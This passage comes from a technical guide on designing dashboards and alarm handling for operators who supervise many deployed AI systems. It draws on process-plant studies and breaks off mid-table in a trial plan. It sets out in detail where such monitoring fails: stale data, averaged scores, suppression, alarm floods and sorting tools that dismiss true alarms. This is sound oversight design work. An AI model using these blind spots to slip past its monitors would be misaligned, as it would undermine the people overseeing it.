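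| 3 | One system in detail | All six indicators, split by scanner or patient group, and recent outputs |
| 4 | Diagnosis, for engineers | Calibration by confidence bin, drift by input, model versions and data-feed logs |

The overview has to stay visible while the operator uses the other levels. UNH VisLab's *Monitoring*, a university design guide, recommends a single unobscured screen for essential monitoring, where key information is visible without clicking. If the Level 2 screen covered the overview, an operator who spent ten minutes on one system would not see the other 19 during that time.

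An overview's usefulness depends on which indicators it shows. Smallman and Cook (2013) warn in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* that watching a few key indicators can delay detection if they are the wrong ones. In our example, a fault that shows up only as input drift would not appear on Level 1, so the engineers would have to find it in their daily report.

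### Making normal values easy to ignore

Nobody can read 60 numbers every few minutes, so EPRI's screens have grey backgrounds and low contrast, and use alarm colours only for alarms. The older screens at the power station where EPRI tested them used bright red and yellow for both normal and abnormal conditions, so the colours had lost their meaning. EPRI also advises against using colour alone to mark an important condition. Alarms should also have a symbol, which helps colour-blind operators.

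A number such as 94% is useful only to someone who remembers what is normal. EPRI's designers replaced most numbers with a pointer on a vertical scale that marks the normal range and the alarm limits. When the normal ranges line up across a row of scales, a pointer outside its range is easy to spot. The software may have to redraw the normal range for an AI system's recent accuracy as labels arrive, because the control limits narrow with more labeled cases.

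The operator also needs to know which way a value is moving. If 12% of inputs are out of range, the share may be rising from 3% or falling from 18%. Smallman and Cook describe nuclear operators who printed their screens and wrote down values to see changes, and drone operators who noted starting values on their screens. At EPRI's power station, operators could build trend graphs on request but seldom did, and they said they had no time to do so in an emergency. The screen should therefore show trends by default, each over a time span that suits the indicator, perhaps an hour for out-of-range inputs and a week for accuracy. Each graph should also show the normal range, because on a tightly scaled axis a harmless change from 94.0% to 93.6% can look like a sharp drop.

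Sixty graphs would not fit on an overview. Smallman and Cook propose a small icon instead. A bar shows how far the value is from normal, a triangle shows its direction, and a bold outline means it is getting worse. The icon stays grey until the value reaches an alarm limit. Its developers later tested it against plain numbers and trend graphs, with 4, 12 or 24 indicators on screen. People detected problems earlier with the icons and could effectively monitor nearly five times as many indicators, though at first they underestimated how useful the icons would be. The control-system maker Emerson helped pay for this work and had a commercial interest in the design. Even the largest test had fewer than half as many indicators as our overview.

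### Stale and missing data

The screen should show the age of the newest label behind an accuracy figure, because an outdated figure can look healthy. Suppose a hospital checks its AI scan reader against radiologists' findings, and the reporting system stops sending those findings at 9 a.m. The scan reader's recent accuracy will stay at 94% all day because no new labels arrive to change it. The software may still recalculate the figure every ten minutes from the same 50 cases, so the time of the last calculation would be misleading.

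Each indicator needs its own age limit. The value for out-of-range inputs might be marked as stale after two missed checks (20 minutes), while the limit for accuracy could be several hours. Once a value passes its limit, the display should replace the pointer with a crossed-out scale and a message such as "no labels since 9:00".

EPRI's designers first used bars to show the signals that controllers sent to valves and other devices, but the bars vanished when the signal was zero. They changed to pointers because people notice something that is present more readily than something that is absent.

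### Do redesigned screens help?

The most widely quoted comparison took place in 2004 at an ethylene plant. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes how 21 operators handled simulated upsets based on past incidents at the site. Ten used traditional screens, and 11 used screens based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, the group behind the 37-console survey.

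| | Traditional screens | Redesigned screens |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Average time to deal with an event | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Events handled successfully | 70% | 96% |

The differences are large, but the screens may not explain all of them. The two groups came from different units of the site, and each used its own unit's screens and simulator. The researchers matched the upsets and considered the groups equally skilled, but did not assign operators to screens at random. The redesigned screens also differed in several ways, including their trends, colours, navigation and access to procedures, so the study can't show which change helped.

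The sponsors had an interest in the result. Honeywell, which sells control systems, leads the consortium. The article's author worked for Human Centered Solutions, an associate member (Reising and Bullemer, 2015, *Operator Situation Awareness & Delivering ASM-compliant High Performance HMIs*). PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, was still printing the two completion times two decades later. Even if we accept the study's figures, operators with the better screens failed to notice 52% of events before the alarm, so good screens don't remove the need for alarms.

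EPRI's test had a fairer design but only eight operators. Each ran the same four scenarios on a power-station simulator twice in half a day, once with the old screens and once with new ones. Four started with the old screens and four with the new. The clearest result came from a scenario in which an air damper stuck while the operator was reducing the plant's output. The first time they ran it, all four operators with new screens noticed the stuck damper, and none of the four with old screens did. If the screens made no difference, a result this favourable to the new ones would happen by chance once in 70 times.

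The results for the other faults were different. The table shows how many of the eight operators noticed each one. For some faults, EPRI reports the number of operators who missed them instead, and it mentions no misses for the tank valve with the old screens.

| Fault | Old screens | New screens |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck air damper | 3 | 6 |
| Stuck valve on a water tank | 8 | 6 |
| Stuck turbine valve | 7 | 6 |
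| Stuck damper on a coal mill | 1 | 1 |
| Total, out of 32 | 19 | 19 |

The totals are equal. Operators also took about the same time with both sets of screens, and one operator with each set lost the unit's entire output in the hardest scenario. EPRI's summary nevertheless concludes that operators detected malfunctions earlier and more easily with the new screens. PAS, the consultancy that wrote the report, had also published the handbook whose methods the new screens followed.

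Operators did equally well overall with the old and new screens, even though they had used the old ones for years and the new ones for about an hour. They also preferred the new screens, especially the built-in trends and the overview. Their lack of practice with the new screens may have hidden a benefit, but only a longer trial could show that.

The missed valves exposed a fault in the new screens, which showed a valve's commanded and actual positions on separate bars and so made a mismatch hard to see. EPRI's designers then put both on one scale. A screen for AI systems needs the same feature. If the operator tells the software to hold a system's results, the screen should show both the command and whether results have actually stopped going out. A control system can show the wrong state, as at Milford Haven, where it showed a closed valve as open.

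The operators in both comparisons monitored flows, pressures and valve positions, which they had understood for years, rather than calibration error, drift or override rates. The results therefore support layered screens, visible limits and built-in trends for AI systems only by analogy.

### Grouping by system, indicator or task

How a screen groups its indicators affects which faults are easy to see. EPRI's power station has eight mills that grind coal, and the new screens grouped the mills' measurements in three ways. Each mill had its own control screen, and an overview compared the same measurement across all eight. Two more screens gathered what an operator needs for a runback, a rapid cut in the plant's output.

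Operators saw the advantage of each display. One easily noticed a damper problem on the mill overview and said that finding it on the old screens would have meant checking eight displays and remembering the numbers. Others liked having everything for a runback in one place.

The same choices apply to AI systems:

| Grouping | Makes easy to see | Makes hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| By AI system | Several indicators getting worse in one system | A small change shared by many systems |
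| By indicator type | One system that differs from the rest, or a shared change | Several small changes in one system |
| By task at risk | Which service a fault endangers, and whether a backup still works | A fault in a data feed that serves several tasks |

Suppose five systems use the same image server, which begins to corrupt a few files, and the out-of-range share in each system rises to 9%. The normal range is 2% to 10%, so none of the systems raises an alarm. Each value looks acceptable on a separate screen, but five pointers near the top of the range look suspicious when they are side by side. If each pointer were that high in a tenth of checks, independently of the others, all five would be that high together in only one of every 100,000 checks.

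A grid can combine two of these groupings. With one row per system and one column per indicator, the operator can spot a faulty system by looking across its row and a change shared by several systems by looking down a column. The rows can be ordered by task. A hospital, for example, might put the scan reader next to the program that sorts the radiologists' reading list, under the heading "Stroke care". This order might separate systems that share a data feed, so a small feed symbol beside each name would help the operator connect them.

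### Object displays

An object display combines several values into one shape. In a polar plot, also called a radar plot, each indicator has its own spoke, and lines join the values into a polygon. The designer can scale the spokes so that normal operation gives a regular shape. When one value falls, its corner moves inwards.

Combining many indicators into one shape lets people recognise a distortion without reading any numbers. In one laboratory comparison, people detected changes in a set of gauges faster and more accurately when a single surface represented all of them than when each had a coloured square in a heat map. Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell's proximity compatibility principle, published in 1995, predicts that combining values in one object helps when the task requires people to combine them mentally, but can make it harder to read one value by itself.

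EPRI's designers tried polar plots on the mill overview, with one spoke for each of the eight mills. But the station normally runs only seven mills, so the plot had a wedge missing even during normal operation. One operator said that with four mills off, the plot looked like a "squashed bug". The designers replaced the plots with rows of small scales, though they still considered a polar plot suitable for showing different measurements of a single mill.

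A six-spoke plot for each AI system would have the same problem. Systems whose labels arrive late would always have a dent where recent accuracy is missing. The designer would also have to reverse some scales, because high accuracy is good but high calibration error is bad. The override rate can't go on such a scale, since a very low rate can be good or bad.

The order of the spokes also affects the shape. Suppose three of the six indicators fall to 40% of their normal length. If they are next to each other, the polygon keeps 52% of its normal area. If they alternate with the normal ones, it keeps only 40%. An operator could judge the second case worse, although the values are the same. Polar plots may therefore be less suited to the overview than to a Level 3 screen, where someone is studying one system whose indicators all have current data.

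### Combining indicators into one score

A combined index is one score computed from several indicators. It would reduce the overview from 60 indicators to 20 scores. The designer first has to convert every indicator to a common scale, such as 0 to 100, where 100 is best. This requires debatable judgements, such as whether a drift statistic of 0.24 is as bad as an accuracy of 85%.

Suppose five of a system's indicators score 98 and the sixth scores 40. Then:

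mean = (5 × 98 + 40) ÷ 6 = 88

minimum = 40

If the site treats any score above 80 as healthy, the mean hides the fault. Averaging works only when good values can make up for a bad one, and in AI systems they often can't. For example, excellent calibration last week doesn't help if the scans arriving now are corrupt.

A stricter limit on the mean would help only partly. Suppose the healthy scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The mean of six varies less, with a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √6, or about 2. But averaging also divides a change in one indicator by six:

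| Change | On the indicator's own scale | On the mean of six |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator falls by 15 points | 3 standard deviations | 1.2 standard deviations |
| All six fall by 5 points | 1 standard deviation each | 2.4 standard deviations |

The mean of the indicators is poor at revealing a fault in one of them but good at revealing a slight decline in all of them. This advantage shrinks when the indicators share data, because their random variations cancel out less.

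The minimum has the opposite weakness: it reacts to every noisy indicator. If each indicator has a 1% chance of falling below the limit in a ten-minute period when nothing is wrong, the minimum of six has a 5.9% chance. With 20 systems, at least one minimum would be falsely low in 70% of periods, the same rate as for at least one false alarm among 120 separate alarms.

A weighted mean gives some indicators more influence. Suppose recent accuracy has a weight of 40% and the other five have 12% each. If accuracy is the indicator at 40, the index is 75. If input drift is at 40, the index is 91, which makes the fault even harder to notice than with equal weights. Weights make sense if engineers have fitted them to a good number of past faults, which a new site won't have. When several indicators respond to the same cause, such as a broken scanner, their weights add up, so that fault affects the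 index more than the individual weights suggest.

Missing data can make an index improve during a fault. If the indicator at 40 stops updating and the software leaves it out, the mean rises from 88 to 98 and the minimum from 40 to 98. The screen would appear to show a recovery, although the operator had lost the only evidence of the fault.

Rules avoid this by producing a state and a reason instead of a number. For the scan reader, the software might apply the first rule that fits:

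1. If input data are missing or stale, show "Unknown: no input data".
2. If too many inputs are out of range, show "Hold results: bad inputs".
3. If accuracy is below its limit on at least 50 recent labels, show "Stop or send to reviewers".
4. If drift is high and confidence is falling, show "Call an engineer".
5. Otherwise, show "Normal".

The rules specify what the operator should do, and the alarm review has already produced most of the material for them. Their weakness is that the last rule treats any combination the team did not foresee as normal, and six indicators that can each be normal, doubtful or bad have 729 possible combinations. A slight decline in all six would go unnoticed, although a mean is best at revealing this kind of fault.

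| Method | Result with one indicator at 40 | Result if that indicator stops updating | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88 | 98 | Engineers looking for a slow, general decline |
| Minimum | 40 | 98 | Few indicators, little noise, and any single failure is serious |
| Weighted mean | 75 or 91 | 98 | Many past faults to set the weights, and good values really do offset bad ones |
| Rules | A named problem and response | "Unknown", if a rule covers it | The operator has to act |

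Rules are the best choice for the operator's overview, with the three indicators shown beside the state so that the operator can check it. Engineers can watch the mean as a backup. A numerical index should not have a percentage sign, since an index of 88 doesn't mean that 88% of outputs are right. A single score for the whole site would be worse, because it can hide a low-scoring system. If 19 systems score 98 and one scores 40, the average is about 95.

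Smallman and Cook's design for supervising several military missions combines vehicle and sensor readings into indicators for each mission, such as its resilience. It shows relevant conditions, such as weather, beside these indicators so that a supervisor can see a likely reason for a decline. Smallman and Cook present the design as an early concept and report no test of it.

### A dashboard for thousands of AI agents

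*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a dashboard for organisations that run thousands of AI agents at once. Its charts summarise what the agents are doing, what stage their tasks have reached and how often people intervene. Selecting a chart opens a chat window in which a language model explains the trends and answers questions. Other screens show an individual agent's activity record and let an authorised person give it instructions or correct it.

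This arrangement has some of the layers that plants use. The charts give an overview, and the activity records provide detail. The records also include each change of state and each exchange with a person, which would help someone reconstruct a failure.

The charts are less useful for spotting one faulty agent. Suppose 2,000 agents do equal numbers of tasks and need human help with 5% of them. If one agent starts needing help with every task, the overall rate rises only to 5.05%. An agent that makes mistakes without asking for help wouldn't raise it. The description also includes no normal ranges or alarm limits for the charts. To find single failures, the overview would need something like a count of agents outside their own limits, with a link to each agent.

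The chat window adds another AI output for the operator to judge. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people who could question a language model about an AI's verdicts nearly always gave in when the verdict was wrong, which is a reason for caution. Reading an explanation also takes longer than noticing a pointer outside its normal range, which matters under time pressure.

Cheng and colleagues do not report testing this dashboard with operators, so there is no evidence yet that one person can use it to manage thousands of agents. Its stated uses include finding bottlenecks and deciding when to give agents more autonomy. Engineers and managers do this work and have time to study a chart, so the design suits them better than it suits someone who has to stop a failing agent within minutes.

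### Screens that adapt

Software could also rearrange the screen as conditions change, for instance by moving the worst system to the top. This might help because operators need different information at different times. EPRI notes that a screen for normal operation will probably lack what an operator needs in an upset.

The argument against sorting rows by severity is that people learn where things are. An experienced operator looks for the scan reader in the third row without reading the labels. If the software re-sorts 20 rows every ten minutes, the operator has to search for the scan reader each time. The rows might also move just as the operator reaches for a button, so that the command to hold results goes to the wrong system.

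*When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis written with the control-system maker ABB, examines how generative AI might adapt screens in the oil and gas industry. Öberg interviewed eight operators, reviewed earlier research and drew up six design principles, then discussed them with six designers in a workshop. The principles favour limited, predictable changes that keep positions stable and leave the operator in control. Some of the earlier studies found that adaptive screens reduce mental effort, while others found that they make a system less predictable. Öberg did not build a working prototype, so the principles rest on opinion and on other people's experiments.

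Designers can get much of the benefit without moving anything on the overview. EPRI's runback screens were adapted to a situation in advance, and the operator chose when to open them. Similarly, opening one of the redesigned displays at the ethylene plant automatically brought up related ones in a fixed arrangement. In the invented example, the overview could keep all 20 rows in place and reserve a side panel for the system that most needs attention. The panel would show the system's name and the reason it needs attention, and its contents would not change until the operator dismissed them.

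## Handling an alarm flood

A side panel for the system that most needs attention doesn't help much when all 20 systems need attention at once. Suppose, in the invented example, that the 20 AI systems share one data feed, and at 2 p.m. a software update makes the feed write values into the wrong fields. Data keep arriving, so nothing looks stale, but every system is reading wrong values. Suppose the site also skipped the alarm review, so any of the 120 indicators can raise an alarm. Each system then raises three, for a drop in confidence, a jump in input drift and too many inputs outside the expected range, which makes 60 alarms in total.

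### One failed feed and 60 alarms

The software checks one system every 30 seconds to get round all 20 in ten minutes, so three new alarms arrive every half-minute. If each takes the 19 to 26 seconds that professional operators needed in a simulator, then:

60 × 19 seconds = 19 minutes

60 × 26 seconds = 26 minutes

When the last alarms arrive, after nine and a half minutes, the operator has dealt with only 21 to 30 of the 60. If each alarm took three minutes, as we assumed earlier for AI alarms, handling all 60 would take three hours.

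Now add a second, unrelated fault. Engineers installed a faulty model on System 12 that morning, and its recent accuracy falls below the limit during the flood. In a list ordered by time, the operator sees this:

| Time | System | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 1 | Low confidence |
| 14:00:00 | 1 | Input drift |
| 14:00:00 | 1 | Inputs out of range |
| 14:00:30 | 2 | Low confidence |
| | | *32 more alarms* |
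| 14:05:30 | 12 | Low recent accuracy |
| 14:06:00 | 13 | Low confidence |
| | | *22 more alarms* |
| 14:09:30 | 20 | Inputs out of range |

An operator who works down the list reaches the accuracy alarm 6 to 10 minutes after it arrives. If the operator gives up on the list, they may never reach the alarm, and System 12 will then go back into service with a faulty model when someone repairs the feed.

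Once the operator or the software recognises the feed as the common cause, two lines are enough:

| Time | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Shared data feed: bad data (20 systems, 60 alarms) | Hold all results and call the data-feed engineer |
| 14:05 | System 12: low recent accuracy | Keep this system stopped until an engineer has checked the model |

The alarm review would have reduced the flood but not prevented it. It would have turned the confidence alarms into alerts and the drift alarms into a report, leaving 20 alarms for the feed fault, twice the number that starts a flood. According to Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium concluded in 2006 that better alarm settings in process plants can also shrink floods considerably, but not to a size that operators can handle.

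At Milford Haven, operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. According to exida's *Delivering Situation Awareness During an Alarm Flood*, they missed the alarm for a high level in the flare system. The incident report, quoted in Yokogawa's *Ensuring Effective Decision Support in a Crisis*, attributes the explosion to failures to manage the upset, not to the lightning that preceded it. An operator who finds one cause for a flood may therefore still need to keep looking.

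Designers also shouldn't count on a stressed operator to find the one alarm that doesn't fit with the rest. exida's *Product Spotlight SILAlarm v2.10 Alarm Flood Suppression* reproduces figures from IEC 61511, a process safety standard, in which a trained person's chance of failure is 0.01% to 1% without stress and 50% to 100% under stress. These values are rough, but they are a good reason to have software reduce the number of alarms the operator sees during a flood.

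### Grouping alarms by common cause

Engineers first record which systems share each data feed, model or supplier, so that the software can group their alarms. The software looks for clusters, such as five systems on one feed raising the same alarm within ten minutes. In the example, the fifth system raises its alarms at 14:02, so the software can detect the cluster after 15 alarms. It puts one alarm for the feed at the top of the list, with the others under it, and the operator opens the raw data to confirm the cause.

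Five is a safe threshold because, if each check has a 1% chance of a false breach and the systems are independent, five or more of the 20 will breach the same limit in the same round only about once in 14 years. Such a cluster shows that the breaches have a common cause, but that cause might not be the feed.

Grouping alarms can hide a second fault that raises the same kind of alarm. Suppose a sensor that supplies only System 7 breaks at 2:20 p.m. System 7's out-of-range alarm is already in the group, so nothing on the screen changes. The fault becomes visible when engineers repair the feed, because 19 systems return to normal and System 7 doesn't. The software should then take System 7's alarm out of the group and sound it again. It should also group only the alarms that the suspected cause would produce. Bad data that began at 2 p.m. can't explain errors in cases from that morning, so System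 12's accuracy alarm stays on its own line.

Software can also find groups of alarms in past records. Leva, in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical Systems*, describes a trial on five weeks of alarms from a British oil and gas site. Three of 38 alarms were enough to predict, with a 90% chance, that a wellhead's shutdown valves would close. The prediction came 15 seconds before the valves closed, which is less time than an operator needs to handle one alarm. Leva suggests that the site could show operators fewer alarms. But an alarm that adds nothing to the prediction of one event may be the only sign of another, so it's safer to group such alarms than to remove them.

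### Marking the first alarm and matching earlier floods

When a compressor trips, dozens of alarms may follow within seconds, and the earliest often points to the cause. Some displays therefore mark the first alarm until the operator resets it. This works only if the recorded times are more precise than the delay between the cause and its effects. In our example, System 1's alarm comes first only because the software checked that system first, so the mark would lead the operator to the wrong place. Checking the feed directly once a minute would be a better source for the first alarm.

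A single mark also draws attention away from any independent fault that starts later. The software can reduce this risk by marking the first alarm in each group and every alarm that belongs to no group.

Matching works from a library of earlier floods, each stored with its cause and the response that worked. When a new flood starts, the software compares it with the library and shows the operator the closest case. One simple measure is:

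similarity = alarms in both floods ÷ alarms in either flood

Suppose the same feed failed in March and caused the same 60 alarms. Today's flood has those 60 plus the accuracy alarm from System 12, so the similarity is 60 ÷ 61, or 98%. Early in the flood, the software has to compare today's first alarms with the first alarms from March. If it compared today's first 15 with all 60 from March, the similarity would be only 25%.

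An operator who sees "98% match: feed failure" will probably do what worked in March and miss the one alarm that makes today different. The display should therefore list the differences beside the score, including alarms that sounded in March but not today. A library of past floods also doesn't help with a fault that has never happened before, and the closest match may be a poor one.

### Suppression and shelving

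With state-based suppression, engineers decide in advance which alarms to hide in each operating state. For the state "feed out of service", they might hide the confidence, drift and out-of-range alarms on all 20 systems and keep the accuracy alarms and one alarm for the feed. The software enters this state when its own check of the feed fails.

If the software wrongly stays in that state after the repair, 60 of the 120 indicators will remain silent. The state should end as soon as the feed passes its check, and it should expire after perhaps 30 minutes unless the operator renews it. While the state lasts, suppression also hides System 7's broken sensor. To keep a hidden fault from sending out a wrong result, the software can limit suppression to AI systems whose results it is holding. Refineries often lack this safeguard. If a system has to keep running, it should keep its alarms, or people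 should review its outputs.

Shelving lets the operator hide a single alarm for a limited time. It suits an alarm that keeps repeating while an engineer works on its cause, but it's too slow for a large flood. Even at five seconds each, shelving 60 alarms would take five minutes. Suppose the operator shelves an accuracy alarm on System 4 after a fall from 94% to 84%, and a new fault then takes accuracy down to 60%. Unless a second limit, such as 70%, overrides the shelving, the operator won't learn of the new fault until the shelving time runs out.

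With both methods, hidden alarms should stay on a list that the operator can open at any time, and the overview should show how many there are. Each alarm should reappear automatically when its set time is up. The software should log who or what hid it, when and why, so that engineers can look for hidden faults the next day and the next shift knows what it is taking over.

### Flood displays tested with operators

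The consortium tested new alarm lists in 2007 and 2008 with 45 working operators from Sasol's synthetic fuel plants in Secunda, South Africa. Peter Bullemer, Jason Laberge and two colleagues describe the trial in Chemical Processing. Each operator faced six simulated floods lasting 8 to 10 minutes and averaging 110 alarms per 10 minutes. Only about 30 of the alarms were distinct, and the rest were repeats. The operators had to identify where each problem was, which alarms mattered and what had gone wrong.

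The trial compared three displays. The first was the usual chronological list. The second had a panel for each area of the plant, with the newest alarms at the top, and the third showed each area's alarms along a timeline. All three let operators filter the list to one area.

The researchers had taught all the operators to pick an area from the overview, show only its alarms, look for a pattern and then acknowledge those alarms together. Operators who kept to this method scored higher, and the difference was larger with the timeline than with the usual list. This is a correlation, since operators chose how closely to follow the method, and better operators may have been more willing to adopt it. Many went back to their old habits despite two hours of training. Some thought they did better the old way, because they noticed fewer alarms and didn't know what they had missed.

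*Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) tested two displays with 24 certified operators. Those who used the timeline display and filtered it by area responded to more events, and made fewer false responses, than those who used the traditional list. Because the study tested the timeline display and the filtering method together, we can't tell how much the display contributed. The consortium paid for the study, and Sasol later adopted the design on a Honeywell system. After a three-month trial in a Sasol control room, all the operators in one area and half of those in another chose the new display, though this shows only that they liked it.

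Slowing alarms down may help more than rearranging them. JPT's *Abnormal-Situation Management in Offshore Operations* (2013) summarises a consortium study in which software limited the rate at which alarms appeared. Operators' scores improved by 190% for knowing where the problems were and by 46% for understanding them. The first figure partly reflects how badly they did without the limit. If a perfect score is 100, an average can improve by 190% only if it starts below 35. The underlying paper was not peer reviewed, and JPT doesn't give the number of operators.

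Slowing alarms down means the operator sees some of them late. If the software released our 61 alarms at one a minute, the accuracy alarm from System 12 would appear at 14:36, half an hour late. High-priority alarms would have to skip the queue, and the operator would need to see how many alarms were waiting.

An experiment for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, suggests that display design may improve operators' performance less than expected. Six two-person crews of nuclear operators each completed 16 trials under eight combinations of alarm display, alarm reduction and suppression. The crews compensated for differences between designs by changing how they gathered information. Their opinions varied more from design to design than their performance did.

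### Five alarms instead of 250

The Center for Operator Performance tested suppression on an alarm flood with a second fault hidden inside it. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes the experiment, in which 11 ethylene plant operators worked on a realistic simulator. A refrigeration compressor tripped, and while the operator was isolating the plant, a valve that the screen showed as closed stayed open.

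Each operator went through four versions in random order, with a different faulty valve each time. The alarm system produced about 250 alarms, or about five when it suppressed alarms according to the plant's state. The operator worked with or without automation that carried out most of the shutdown, which cut the number of control moves from about 120 to eight.

Operators reported a much lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant burned off about as much gas. The researchers totaled the gas burned from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so the result suggests that operators didn't find the valve much sooner. Suppressing alarms removed the distraction but added no evidence about the valve. The automation reduced both the workload and the amount of gas burned.

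Chemical Processing closes by claiming that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35% to 70%, but these figures combine the effects of suppression and automation, so they shouldn't be used to justify suppression alone. The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail, whereas on a normal shift nobody would have told them to look for a second fault.

### The formaldehyde plant experiments

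A European research project compared alarm lists, procedures and AI advice on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports observations of 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. After an hour of training, each participant spent an hour on three faults of increasing difficulty.

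The participants worked in four groups:

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No priorities | Paper | No |
| 2 | Priorities shown | Paper | No |
| 3 | Priorities shown | On screen | No |
| 4 | Priorities shown | On screen | Yes |

Group 1 reacted more slowly than the other groups, opened more screens than necessary and acknowledged more alarms, and some of its members tried the wrong procedure first. According to Leva, performance on the easy and medium tasks was similar with paper and on-screen procedures. Alarm priorities therefore seem to have helped more than moving the procedures to a screen, though Amazu and colleagues present observations rather than a statistical comparison.

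In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but they all kept turning to the other alarms. This was barely a flood, since a timeline in Leva's slides lists 17 alarms over about 15 minutes. Telling an operator to ignore 60 alarms is therefore unlikely to work while the screen still shows them.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 people who had on-screen procedures with 25 who also had an AI. The AI had two parts. The first used a model of the plant to identify the likely fault, sometimes before any alarm, and selected the steps to follow. The second calculated an exact setting, such as a nitrogen flow, which the software showed only if it fell within the range the first part classified as safe.

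The performance results were mixed. People with the AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back faster, kept closer to the prescribed actions and had fewer alarms. But about the same share of each group recovered the plant, and the consequences were about equally serious. When the alarms multiplied in the hardest scenario, people with the AI found it difficult to recover the plant and follow the recommended settings precisely. A combined performance rating favoured the group without the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the AI group's faster recovery, because the paper defines the rating by recovery time.

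In their answers to questions, people with the AI reported less workload but showed less awareness of the situation, contrary to the paper's abstract, in which awareness increased. Among people with the AI, those who accepted its suggestions more often were more aware and rated it as more helpful, and those who trusted it more reacted faster. These correlations don't show that accepting advice makes people more aware, since people who understood the situation may have found the advice easier to accept. They are also weak statistical evidence, because Abbas and colleagues had dozens of measures and picked out the correlations stronger than 0.4. With 25 people, about one in 20 pairs of unrelated measures would correlate that strongly by chance.

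Amazu and colleagues also saw people struggle to follow both the AI and the on-screen procedure. Some participants thought the two conflicted and gave up on the AI, while others used it only when they were short of time. During an alarm flood, it would be better for the AI to point to the right step in the site's own procedure than to write a second set of instructions.

### AI that sorts or predicts alarms

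Several vendors released AI tools for alarms in 2026, including the alarm-forecasting assistant that Honeywell had tried at Port Arthur. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant's predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded, less than the 12 minutes Honeywell reported for the first pilot. SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* reports that the assistant is also part of a larger product that Honeywell planned to sell from the third quarter of 2026.

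In September, ControlRooms launched a set of AI agents that it says can find unusual patterns across thousands of instruments before ordinary alarms sound (Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*). In computing, NeuBird has gone further and put an AI agent in charge of incidents, with people joining when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president claims that some customers received millions of alerts a day before they signed up, and that one had a 900-person chat channel just for sorting incidents (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*).

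These are all developers' claims about their own products, and none includes the counts of misses and false alarms needed to judge a forecaster.

Ordinary alarm clean-up can also achieve a great deal. Emerson says that alarms at Romania's Petromidia refinery fell from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000 after engineers used its software to find and correct the most troublesome ones (reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*). Fifty thousand a month is still about 12 every ten minutes across the refinery, so whether it meets the target of one per operator every ten minutes depends on how many operators share them. Clean-up is also easier to check than an AI model's judgements, because engineers can inspect every changed limit.

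A forecast is most useful before a flood starts, when the operator may still be able to prevent it. Once 60 alarms are on the screen, forecasts of more alarms would add to the operator's load. Sorting is more useful at that point, but it is also riskier because the tool determines which alarms the operator doesn't see.

A sorting tool is effectively a 21st AI system for the operator to supervise. If it reads the same data feed as the other 20, it may fail just when the operator needs it. It should have a separate data source and its own indicators, and if it stops working, the display should return to the full alarm list.

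### Checking the alarms that software dismisses

An operator soon notices the false alarms that a sorting tool lets through, but doesn't see the true alarms it dismisses. The direct way to find these is to have someone recheck a random sample of the dismissed alarms.

Suppose the site in the invented example lets all 120 indicators raise alarms after one breach, which gives about 88 alarms a shift, 1.8 of them true. An AI tool passes eight to the operator and dismisses 80. An engineer rechecks eight of the dismissed alarms at three minutes each, which takes 24 minutes a shift.

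That sample would quickly expose a very bad tool, but it is slow to prove that a tool is good. If the tool dismisses 5% of true alarms, only about one in 890 of its dismissed alarms is true. When a random sample contains no misses, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size. So:

3 × 890 = 2,670 rechecks, with no true alarm among them

2,670 × 3 minutes = about 133 hours of work

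This would take more than five months at eight rechecks a shift and two shifts a day, and it might have to start again if the supplier updates the tool. The rechecks also come too late to help with the flood in which the miss occurred.

Engineers can get an answer sooner by running the tool on stored alarms from known faults. If it lets through every one of 60 true alarms, it probably misses fewer than 5% of alarms from faults of that kind. They can also recheck every high-priority alarm it dismisses, since there should be few of them. Neither check would reveal whether the tool dismisses low-priority alarms from an unrecorded kind of fault, so the site should also keep checking a small random sample.

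## Testing the display with operators and reviewing it in use

Engineers can try out alarm limits and sorting tools on stored data, but this can't show whether an operator will notice the right alarm and respond correctly. The site therefore has to test the display with operators before it goes into service and keep checking it while it is in use.

### A trial that a site could run

Suppose the site in the invented example wants to replace its present display, a list of alarms in order of time, with an overview of all 20 AI systems and grouped alarms. A trial could follow these steps:

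1. Recruit about ten of the operators who will use the display, from every shift, including some who don't want it.
2. Run the whole trial with one or two people first, to find confusing instructions and broken software.
3. Train everyone until they can find any system, hold its results and release them again without help.
4. Have each operator use both displays, half of them starting with the new one.
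5. Run the four scenarios below with each display, in a varied order and without saying which ones contain a fault.
6. Decide in advance which results would stop the release, such as two operators holding the wrong system's results.

| Scenario | What happens | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Values vary within their usual ranges for an hour | Leave every system running |
| One AI fails quietly | The scan reader starts to miss small bleeds but stays confident, and its recent accuracy slowly falls | Stop it or send its cases to reviewers |
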